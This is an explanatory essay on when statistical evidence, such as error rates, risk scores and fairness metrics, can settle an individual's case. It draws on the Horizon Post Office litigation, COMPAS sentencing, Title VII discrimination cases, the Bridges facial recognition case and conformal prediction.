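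David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher took up this objection in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) and restated the difference in terms of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have named that company, but the fleet figures would have been the same. Some philosophers treat sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. But Enoch and his colleagues doubted that courts should accept more mistaken verdicts just so that the correct ones count as knowledge.

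They gave a practical reason instead. Imagine a spectator deciding whether to pay at the rodeo where 900 people have not. Whatever he does, the figure will stay at about 900, and a court that relies on it will rule against him. Paying gains him nothing, so the rule would encourage everyone to climb the fence. The blue bus case is similar. Suppose the large company caused 80 of 100 accidents that nobody can trace, and a small rival caused the other 20. The large company will pay for all 100, so the rival will pay nothing however badly its drivers behave.

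This explains a lot about the gatecrashers, but it doesn't seem to account for all of the unease. If a judge relied on the figure once, in secret, nobody's behaviour would change, but a spectator who had paid would still have a complaint.

Courts have occasionally used such figures to assign liability without identifying who caused a particular injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other illnesses after their mothers took the drug DES in pregnancy, and decades later they could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. Applied to the buses, that rule would charge the large company for 80% of each loss and the rival for 20%, so across 100 accidents each would pay for about as much harm as it caused.

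### A rate used in defence

When a deployer answers a complaint with its accuracy rate, it argues that the system is right 99.9% of the time and so was probably right this time. This is the blue bus argument used to defend against a claim rather than to support one. Thomson's objection applies equally well, because nothing about the complainant's case caused the rate. The rate is also insensitive, since it would still be 99.9% if the system had made a mistake about her.

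Because the claimant bears the burden of proof, she loses if she has no evidence, whatever the error rate. The rate starts to matter once she has some. Suppose a payment system gets one account in 1,000 wrong, and a customer produces a receipt that contradicts it. Suppose also that customers always produce contrary receipts when the system is wrong, and do so for one in every 500 correct accounts because they muddle their paperwork. The chance that the system is wrong about this customer is then about one in three. If contrary receipts turn up for only one in 5,000 correct accounts, the chance is about five in six. A low error rate is therefore a fair reason to want good evidence from the customer, but it does not replace examining the receipt.

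The argument about incentives also applies differently to a deployer. A spectator cannot control how many others climb the fence, but a deployer controls its own error rate, so letting it rely on that rate rewards it for improving the system. It would also reward the deployer for not investigating. If the rate settled every dispute in the deployer's favor, the deployer would have no reason to keep the logs that could show a mistake, and the customer has no logs of her own.

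In many disputes, defending the system also means accusing the customer. If the system correctly shows that money is missing, she lost it or took it.

### The Horizon calculation

Subpostmasters, who ran Britain's local post offices, were in that position. From around 2000 they did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each trading period, usually four weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference or ask for time to pay. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence.

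Nearly 600 subpostmasters sued, and the High Court's *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019) dealt with whether Horizon was reliable. The Post Office's computing expert, Robert Worden, who had trained as a particle physicist, tried to settle the matter with arithmetic. The High Court judgment reproduces his steps:

- The Post Office had an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years, which makes about 3 million monthly accounts.
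- The claimants' branches were small, with 0.37 times the average number of transactions, so a bug was less likely to strike them. He allowed for this by raising the 3 million to 8 million.
- He imagined a bug that had occurred 16 times and cost about £1,000 each time. The chance of it hitting a given claimant's branch in a given month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
- For there to be even a one in ten chance of such a loss in that month, Horizon would need 50,000 bugs of this kind, because 50,000 × 16 ÷ 8 million = 1/10.

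The experts had found only a handful, so Worden concluded that the claimants could not credibly blame Horizon for their shortfalls.

Worden's arithmetic was sound, apart from a slip that he corrected before cross-examination, but he calculated the wrong probability. He worked out how likely a bug was to hit a branch picked at random, when the court needed to know how likely it was that a bug had caused a shortfall that had already been found. Suppose that, among 3 million accounts, bugs cause 300 unexplained shortfalls, and theft and clerical mistakes cause 200. The chance of a bug hitting any particular account is one in 10,000, yet bugs cause 60% of the unexplained shortfalls. Theft by subpostmasters is also rare, and Worden's figure didn't take that into account.

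The mathematician Jeremy Dawson, in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, compares this to telling a murder trial that the defendant is almost certainly innocent because the yearly homicide rate is one in 100,000. Worden objected in cross-examination that people who joined a lawsuit years later could not have caused Horizon's bugs to affect them. But a fact can change what it is reasonable to believe without causing anything. For example, the chance that two tossed coins are both heads is 25%, and it rises to 50% when you learn that the first is a head.

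Mr Justice Fraser rejected the calculation as "wholly flawed". The claimants were not a random sample, he said, because they had joined the case after finding shortfalls. The bugs did not affect branches at random either. One of them, Dalmellington, appeared to affect only outreach branches, and another affected only foreign currency transactions. Worden had also relied on Horizon's good record in service, which was what the trial was meant to establish. Dalmellington had probably been in the system for five years before anyone discovered it in 2015. It had affected branch accounts in that time, which was overwhelmingly unlikely by Worden's reasoning.

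Fraser then said that a court deciding a single disputed account should look at that branch's activity in that period, weigh the evidence for and against a bug, and decide the likely cause of the shortfall. Whether millions of other accounts were free of the bug does not matter. He thought Worden's exercise amounted to little more than saying that Horizon was "mostly right, most of the time".

Even that would not have helped the Post Office much. If each of the 587 claimants had disputed ten monthly accounts and been right every time, the errors would have made up about 0.2% of the 3 million. Horizon could therefore have been about 99.8% accurate even if every claimant was telling the truth.

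Fraser went further than he needed to when he said he would have refused permission for any statistician to give evidence. A statistician could have explained Worden's mistake in a few minutes and made good use of other figures. Fujitsu said, for example, that more than 10,000 transactions a week needed someone to step in because the Post Office's records did not match a bank's. That is about 0.03% of the roughly 36 million transactions in an average week, but Fraser accepted the evidence of the claimants' expert, who had designed banking systems, that it was far too many.

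### Presuming that the computer worked

*Bates* was a civil case. In English criminal cases, the courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The presumption doesn't involve a number, but it rests on much the same reasoning as Worden's calculation, that computers are usually right, so this one probably was.

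Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament then repealed that section, and the courts relied instead on the presumption that computers operate properly. According to Mayer Brown, civil law had dropped its own version of the requirement in 1995 without putting a presumption in its place.

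A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but she needs evidence of a fault, which the organisation accusing her usually holds. The challenge is therefore frequently "insurmountable", according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note for lawyers. For example, a subpostmaster could see that her till did not balance but could not read Fujitsu's error logs.

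In January 2025, ministers asked for views on changing the rule. They worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works would slow cases, including rape cases that depend on phone messages. They suggested distinguishing such messages from evidence that software generates (UK government press release). That is a good distinction, because nobody seriously doubts that a phone can store a text message, whereas Horizon's shortfalls were calculated by software.

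Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to end the presumption in early 2026. Parallel Parliament records that she first proposed bringing back section 69 and then a milder rule. Under the milder rule, set out in its *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Otherwise the judge would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. She withdrew the proposal on 10 March, after talks with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases.

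The bill became law in April without the change. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron had asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament). A new reliability test will do little for defendants unless they also get that access.

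AI makes the presumption harder to defend. "Working properly" is a fairly clear idea for a till, but a face-matching system working exactly as its developer intended will still sometimes pick out the wrong person. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing, told the ministry's consultation that prosecutors should have to acknowledge the errors of such tools as evidence that can help the defence. The objections to the blue bus don't rule out this use of a rate, because a defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt and does not have to prove that the system was wrong about her.

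### How a risk score is made

The rates discussed so far concern things that have already happened, but courts and prisons also use rates to predict what a person will do. A risk score uses other people's records to estimate how likely someone is to offend again.

To build a risk score, researchers might take 1,000 people who left prison in the same year and find out who was rearrested within two years. They look for facts that were more common among those who were rearrested, such as being young or having many previous convictions, and assign points for each. They then group people by their total points. Suppose 40 of the 100 people with the highest totals were rearrested, compared with 10 of the 100 with the lowest.

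The researchers should then test the points on people whose data wasn't used to build the score, because a formula usually fits the data it came from better than new data. To check ranking, they usually compare pairs of people, one rearrested and one not, and measure how often the rearrested person had the higher score. A result of 50% is no better than chance, and many tools in use reach about 70%. They also check calibration, or whether about 40% of the new people in the highest group are rearrested. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated if the police in a new city make fewer arrests.

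Some tools report a person's rank on a scale from 1 to 10, and users can easily misread it. An 8 means that the person scored higher than about 70% of a comparison group, not that he has an 80% chance of offending.

### The sentence of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. The report for his sentencing included scores from Northpointe's COMPAS tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

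In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence based on accurate information. He could not check how Northpointe's risk tool had weighed his answers, because the company treated its formula as a trade secret, and the scores were based on other people's behaviour. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he could check the facts about himself that had gone into the tool and the judge had also relied on other information. A sentence that depended on the score alone would have raised due process concerns.

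The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to send somebody to prison or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. Any report that includes them must also warn the judge that:

- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from seeing how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores can identify "groups of high-risk offenders", and not a particular high-risk individual;
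- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- the tool's purpose is to help the prison authorities make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not to help judges with sentencing.

These limits are difficult to apply. A judge may consider the score but must not let it determine the sentence. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no point in showing it to her. If it sometimes does, it has made the difference in those cases, perhaps without her noticing. The trial judge said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, which helped the state's case but leaves it unclear what purpose the scores served. They make more sense in the decisions they were designed for, such as whether to offer someone drug treatment.

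The warning about groups is true, but a judge could fairly ask what to do about it. Thomson wanted evidence caused by the event itself, and a crime that has not happened yet cannot have left any traces. A threat or a plan can be evidence of a future crime, but most people awaiting sentence have made neither. A judge who decides without a score will fall back on her own experience of people like the defendant, who are also a group, and one whose outcomes nobody has counted. The objection to the score is therefore more about punishing a man for a prediction than about using group evidence to make it. Loomis could be locked up longer because other young men with similar records had gone on to commit crimes, and he could not change what they had done.

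### A duty to check the tool

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, objected to scores on a different ground. The prison service had assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools, whose results could affect his security level and his chances of parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous, and nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

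Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". An appeal court ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada decided that he did not have to prove this. It found that the service had breached its duty by continuing to use the tools without looking into the concern, which it had known about since 2000.

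Two judges dissented in part. They thought the duty covered facts in a prisoner's file, such as his age and convictions, and that a test result was an opinion, not information. The majority's reading is more sensible, because a wrong score in a prisoner's file can keep him in a high-security prison just as a wrongly recorded conviction can.

Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but his constitutional claims failed, and the court did not find that his scores were wrong. The service could keep using the tools if research supported them. The ruling is still useful to someone in his position because it required the organisation that had the data to check the tools, and an individual prisoner could never have run that study. It also concerned whether the tools had been tested on people like him, which is a different question from whether a tool treats two groups equally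 well.

### An interval around one person

Some psychologists have argued that a court can learn nothing about an individual from risk scores, however well researchers test them. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke (2007) argued this statistically in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*. They examined two widely used tools, one for violence and one mainly for sexual offences.

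When 40 of 100 people with some score are rearrested, the true rate for such people may be a little higher or lower than 40%. Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% confidence interval, a range worked out by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. One standard method, known as Wilson's, gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. With p = 0.4 and n = 100, the interval runs from 31% to 50%. Hart and his colleagues then put n = 1 into the same formula to get an interval for an individual. With p = 0.4, that gives a range from 4% to 92%. They concluded that estimates of one person's risk were "virtually meaningless".

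Other researchers soon objected. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, the statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid (2015) argued at length that the reasoning was seriously mistaken. The formula describes how far a share observed in a sample may be from the true share. In a sample of one person the observed share can only be 0% or 100%, so p = 0.4 with n = 1 is impossible. The 40% came from 100 people, and changing n to 1 discards the data on 99 of them without adding any information about the man in question. The same substitution would make a doctor's prognosis or a forecast of a 40% chance of rain meaningless.

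Imrey and Dawid were right about the mathematics, and nobody should present those individual intervals in court. But Hart and his colleagues had reason to worry that a court told "40%, give or take ten points" may think the range covers all the doubt about the defendant, when it covers only part of it.

| What is in doubt | For a man whose score group has a 40% rate | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
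| The group's true rate | Probably between 31% and 50% | Yes. With 10,000 people the range is 39% to 41% |
| Whether the group suits him | The tool may not work for people like him | Only if the data include people like him |
| What he will do | He will be rearrested or he won't | No |

The interval deals with the top row. *Ewert* and Wisconsin's warning that nobody had tested COMPAS locally were both about the middle row, which brings back the reference class problem. Hart and his colleagues seem to have been trying to measure the bottom row, which needs no interval because the 40% already expresses it. Even if researchers knew the rate to three decimal places, a judge who kept 100 such men in prison to prevent rearrests would be holding about 60 who would not have been rearrested.

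An expert witness can tell a judge in ordinary words that about 40 of every 100 people with this score were rearrested within two years, that the study followed people in another state, and that she does not know whether this man would be rearrested.

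## Does a fair overall result answer one person's discrimination claim?

An employer accused of discrimination may respond that its workforce is balanced, much as an agency accused of a mistake may respond that its system is 95% accurate. American courts have largely rejected the employer's defense, even though plaintiffs often have to rely on group figures themselves.

The main federal law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, a worker says that her employer treated her worse because of her race, for example, and she usually has to prove that this was intentional. In a disparate impact claim, she does not have to prove intent, but must show that a neutral rule, such as a minimum height, excludes a much larger share of one group.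 The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job. Even if it does, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had kept its Black employees in the labour department, and from 1965 anyone who wanted to transfer out needed a high school diploma or a pass in two aptitude tests. The Court struck down these requirements without proof of a racial motive, because they excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

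### The promotion exam in Connecticut

Winnie Teal and three Black colleagues had worked for almost two years as provisional supervisors in Connecticut's welfare department. To keep the posts, they first had to pass a written exam. All four failed, so the state stopped considering them.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
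| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Black candidates passed at 68% of the rate of white candidates, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. More than a year after the four sued, the state promoted 42% of the Black candidates who had passed and 17% of the white ones. It then argued that this final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence.

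In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to reject the argument that a fair overall result defeats an individual's discrimination claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual" from practices that limit her opportunities. If Black candidates had passed the test at the white rate, about 38 would have gone forward instead of 26. Promoting 11 of the 26 did nothing for the 12 or so others who would have passed. Brennan accepted that a balanced workforce could be evidence about whether an employer intended to discriminate, but held that it could not excuse a barrier that had already kept somebody out.

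The ruling sent the case back without giving the four their promotions, so the state could try to show that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs.

Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the four plaintiffs had proved discrimination only by pointing to their group's pass rate, the state should be able to answer with the group's promotion rate. He noted that if only one Black candidate had taken the exam, she could not have brought this kind of claim. He also feared that employers would give up testing and hire by quota.

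Powell was right that the claim starts from group figures, but the pass rate shows whether the exam was a barrier, while the promotion rate shows what the state did for those who passed. His more troubling point was that an employer could make the exam part of one overall decision, leaving only the final figures to challenge. By his reasoning, Connecticut could then have promoted about seven Black candidates, in proportion to their numbers, and escaped liability.

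Hiring software often combines a test, a CV and an interview into a single score, which can make it hard to challenge any one part. Congress partly dealt with this problem in 1991 by letting a worker challenge a whole process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis, but she then has to show that the whole process had a disparate impact. Software may be easier to separate than a committee's judgement, because an expert with access to it can run it again without one factor and see who would have passed.

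### Women's pensions

The Connecticut exam was not known to predict anything well, but in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer relied on a generalisation that everyone accepted as true.

Women live a few years longer than men on average, so their pensions cost the department more, and it made them contribute 14.84% more than men on the same pay. The Court held that this was unlawful discrimination against individual women. If a woman and a man both die ten years after retiring, they will have drawn the same pension, but she will have paid more for hers. Nobody could tell in advance which women would die early, so sex may well have been the best predictor the department had. The Court still held that being fair to women as a class did not justify treating an individual woman unfairly.

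This was a disparate treatment case, because the department openly used sex to set the price. The ruling does not generally stop employers from relying on averages. If a pension fund charged non-smokers more because they live longer, Title VII would not help a non-smoker who died young. The law therefore protects people against generalisations based on a few characteristics, which is much narrower than a right to individual treatment. The Court also refused to make the department refund past contributions, partly out of concern for the finances of pension funds.

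### What a valid test still gets wrong

In a disparate impact case, the employer's main defence is itself a statistic. To validate a test, an employer commonly compares employees' scores with their later performance and looks for a correlation too strong to be chance. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job that 500 of them would do well, and that the test passes 500 people:

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
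|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 325 | 175 | 500 |
| Failed | 175 | 325 | 500 |

The people who passed are nearly twice as likely to be suitable as those who failed. The correlation is 0.3, which is respectable for a hiring test, but the employer has used it to reject 175 people who would have done the job well. The employer will probably never learn who they were, because it only sees the work of people it hires.

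Most of the 175 have no claim under Title VII. If the test excludes one group much more than another, members of the more excluded group can sue, but the employer may defeat their claims by proving the test valid. *Teal* entitles a worker to compete on job-related criteria, but a job-related criterion can still give the wrong result for her. Powell observed that few if any tests accurately reflect every candidate's skills. That is a fair reason to let employers use imperfect tests, since an unstructured interview with a manager may well be worse.

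Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that this defence is too easy to establish for machine learning models. A learning algorithm finds patterns that predict whatever outcome its developer chose, so an employer can nearly always show that its model predicts something. They identified several ways bias can enter a model, including the choice of outcome, past decisions that the model copies, too little data about some groups, and seemingly neutral facts that stand in for race or sex.

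Suppose an employer defines a good recruit as someone who stays three years, and its managers have been driving women out. The model will learn, correctly, that people with career histories typical of women tend to leave, and will give such applicants lower scores. It will look accurate if the employer validates it against its own staff records. A rejected applicant can propose a better model, but she lacks the data to build one.

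In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the American law professor Pauline Kim proposed that an employer whose model disadvantages a group should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, not just that it found a correlation. Under this proposal, an employer would have trouble defending a model that favoured applicants for their web browser, even if browser choice predicted performance well.

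Kim, Barocas and others argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have to search for models with smaller disparities. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate overall but reject different people. If one model rejects 60% of Black applicants and an equally good one rejects 45%, it is hard to call the first a necessity. This proposal gives the work to the party with the data and the engineers, as the Canadian court did when it made the prison service check its own tools. But the second model might also turn away 175 suitable people, and each of them would lose just as much as before, even though the disparity would be smaller.

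Employers worry that choosing a model with race in mind is disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam after the white candidates did much better. Kim answers that a developer who compares models before anyone applies takes nothing from anybody, whereas New Haven took something from people who had already studied for the exam and passed it. That seems right, though some judges may be less persuaded. The 1991 Act clearly forbids changing test scores or using different pass marks by race.

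### Two accounts of COMPAS

An employer could still try to show that its system makes equal mistakes about each group. A dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool used in sentencing Eric Loomis, showed how many meanings "equal" can have. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years.

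| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both described the figures correctly. The difference ProPublica found does not show up in the overall accuracy rates, which were 64% and 67% for the two groups.

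A smaller example shows why both sides could be right. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups and identifies 60% of those in each group who will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Predictive value | 30 of 40, or 75% | 12 of 16, or 75% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

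The tool is right about 158 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 79%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. Suppose the developer adjusts the tool so that in both groups the false positive rate is 10% and it still finds 60% of reoffenders. It now wrongly flags five people in Group A and eight in Group B. The predictive value of a flag becomes 86% in Group A and 60% in Group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on Group B.

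The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value] × sensitivity.

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. A developer could equalise the false positive rate and the predictive value only by finding a much larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time.

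A company can nearly always find some measure on which its tool treats groups equally, and a critic can find another on which it does not. Unequal error rates are still worth investigating, but they do not prove unfairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden illustrates this with coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Imagine two rooms of 20 people, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, ten coins are labelled 80% and ten 20%. In the second, ten are labelled 60% and ten 40%. A predictor who calls heads for every coin above 50% will, on average, be wrong about 20% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second, even though each person was treated as their own coin justified.

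Real people have no labels stating their risk, so Hedden's example cannot show that a real tool is fair. The information COMPAS uses may be worse for some defendants than for others. ProPublica also had to rely on police and court records, and if the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

None of these measures resolves the complaint of an innocent man in Group A whom the tool flags. After the adjustment, the tool still flags five innocent people in his group, and equality with Group B does not correct his score.

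### Suing without the government

American workers now have to bring most disparate impact claims themselves. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give these cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. An executive order cannot remove disparate impact from Title VII, where Congress put it in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue. But she has lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records. Medicaid patients are in roughly the opposite position after *Medina*, because they must leave enforcement to federal officials.

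The leading case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

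Workday does not hire its customers' staff, so Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether Mobley could sue it. In 2024 she let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let his age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) describes claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law. These rulings let Mobley try to prove his case but do not decide whether the software discriminates.

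*Teal* would help him. Even if some of Workday's customers have well-balanced workforces, their final hiring figures will not be a defence if he can show that a screening step unfairly excluded applicants like him.

His case also involves a harm that would not show up in any single employer's figures. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten. If they judge independently, almost no suitable applicant will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, one suitable applicant in ten will be rejected by all of them, although each employer's error rate is still 10%. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary algorithms are wrongful because of this systematic exclusion. Workday's customers set their own requirements, so the real pattern is probably somewhere between these two cases.

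### The equality duty and facial recognition

British public bodies, unlike American employers, must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, which means investigating before anybody proves it has happened.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice and challenged the force in court. He argued that the force had never properly checked the software for bias, but did not allege that it was biased. In response, the force produced an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of which were false.

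| | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 84 | 82% |

The officer found no sign of bias. Many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose faces were so generic that the software often matched them to strangers. About 98% of both the true and the false alerts were for white people.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the officer's figures were not good enough to test for bias because he had counted only people who triggered an alert. He also needed to know how many men and women, and how many people of each ethnic group, had walked past. If 60,000 men and 40,000 women had walked past, the false positive rate would have been about 0.21% for both. If there had been 75,000 men and 25,000 women, the rate for women would have been twice the rate for men.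 Nobody could find out the actual numbers because the force deleted the images of people who did not match, to protect their privacy. The judges concluded that the software itself needed testing.

The force also relied on the officers who checked each match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people misidentify strangers too, which is why criminal courts warn juries about that risk. An officer's check may spare one person a wrongful stop, but the force cannot learn from it whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups.

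Bridges won on the equality duty although the judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased. The lower court had treated that lack of evidence as a point in the force's favour, which the Court of Appeal called putting "the cart before the horse". *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a dispute over whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm. Requiring the government to test it makes sense, because Bridges could not have tested the software himself. But the duty covers only process. A force that tests carefully, finds a disparity and considers it seriously may still be allowed to use the software, and the duty provides no compensation to a person the software misidentifies.

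Shaun Thompson's case against the Metropolitan Police did not rely on this duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) calls this a missed opportunity. The High Court did accept that a policy authorising discriminatory decisions might be unlawful. Page reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

The reasoning in *Bridges* also bears on the Metropolitan Police's reply that eight Black people among ten false alerts was not a statistically significant imbalance. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about one time in 18. If 30% were, it would do so about one time in 600. Even the second result would not prove the software was at fault, because a watchlist with many Black faces on it gives Black passers-by more chances of a false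 match.

According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), London police made 173 arrests in a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, which more than 470,000 people passed. The force also plans to install more cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. More cameras will produce more alerts, but to work out a false positive rate for each group, the force will still need to know the ethnic make-up of the crowd or run tests on volunteers whose ethnicity it knows.

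## What can be guaranteed about a single output?

A man whom police stop by mistake learns nothing about his own match even from separate error rates for men and women, or for each ethnic group. Developers can instead give each output a confidence score, or give a range of answers and promise that such ranges will contain the right one 90% of the time. These numbers are much better evidence about one case than an overall accuracy rate. But they still describe groups of cases, and statisticians have proved that no useful method can guarantee its answer for each person without assumptions about the data.

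### Calibrated scores

A confidence score, like a risk score, should be calibrated. Of the cases that a system scores at 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be true. As a formula,

P(true | score = s) = s.

If a system gives 500 claims a score of 0.8 for ineligibility and staff find that 400 of them are ineligible, the system is calibrated at that score. If only 140 are, it is badly overconfident.

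A calibrated score is a predictive value for everyone who gets that score, so it can help to prove what happened in one case. But to be useful, a score must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant score equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error, although right and wrong answers get the same score. If an agency decides 95% of claims correctly and attaches a score of 0.95 to every decision, its stock reply to complainants is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help them tell whether their own claims were decided correctly.

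Two calibrated systems can also disagree about the same woman. One that uses only her age and earnings might score her at 0.3, while another that also uses her medical record might score her at 0.7. This is the reference class problem again. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, concluded that a person's risk is always relative to some body of information, and that the idea of a single true risk for each person remains deeply problematic, though useful in practice. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a partial remedy. If two models fit the data equally well but disagree about many people, developers can use the disagreements to correct the models until they disagree about few people, but developers still cannot determine any one person's true probability.

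### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns almost any model's output into a range that contains the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a hospital uses software to predict how many days of care patients will need after they leave.

1. The developer trains the model on some past patients and holds out 99 others.
2. She runs the model on the 99 and records a score for each, here the number of days by which the prediction was wrong.
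3. She sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, she takes the 90th as her threshold. Suppose it is 12 days.
4. The model predicts 17 days for a new patient, so the hospital gives a range of 5 to 29 days.

If the new patient comes from the same mix of people as the 99, her error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and so within the range, is 90%. In general, with n held-out cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the threshold is the (1 − α)(n + 1)th smallest error, rounded up. The guarantee is

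P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is what the system knows about the person, Y is the true answer and C(X) is the range. For a yes-or-no question, C(X) is a set that may contain one answer or both. A set with both answers means that the system cannot tell.

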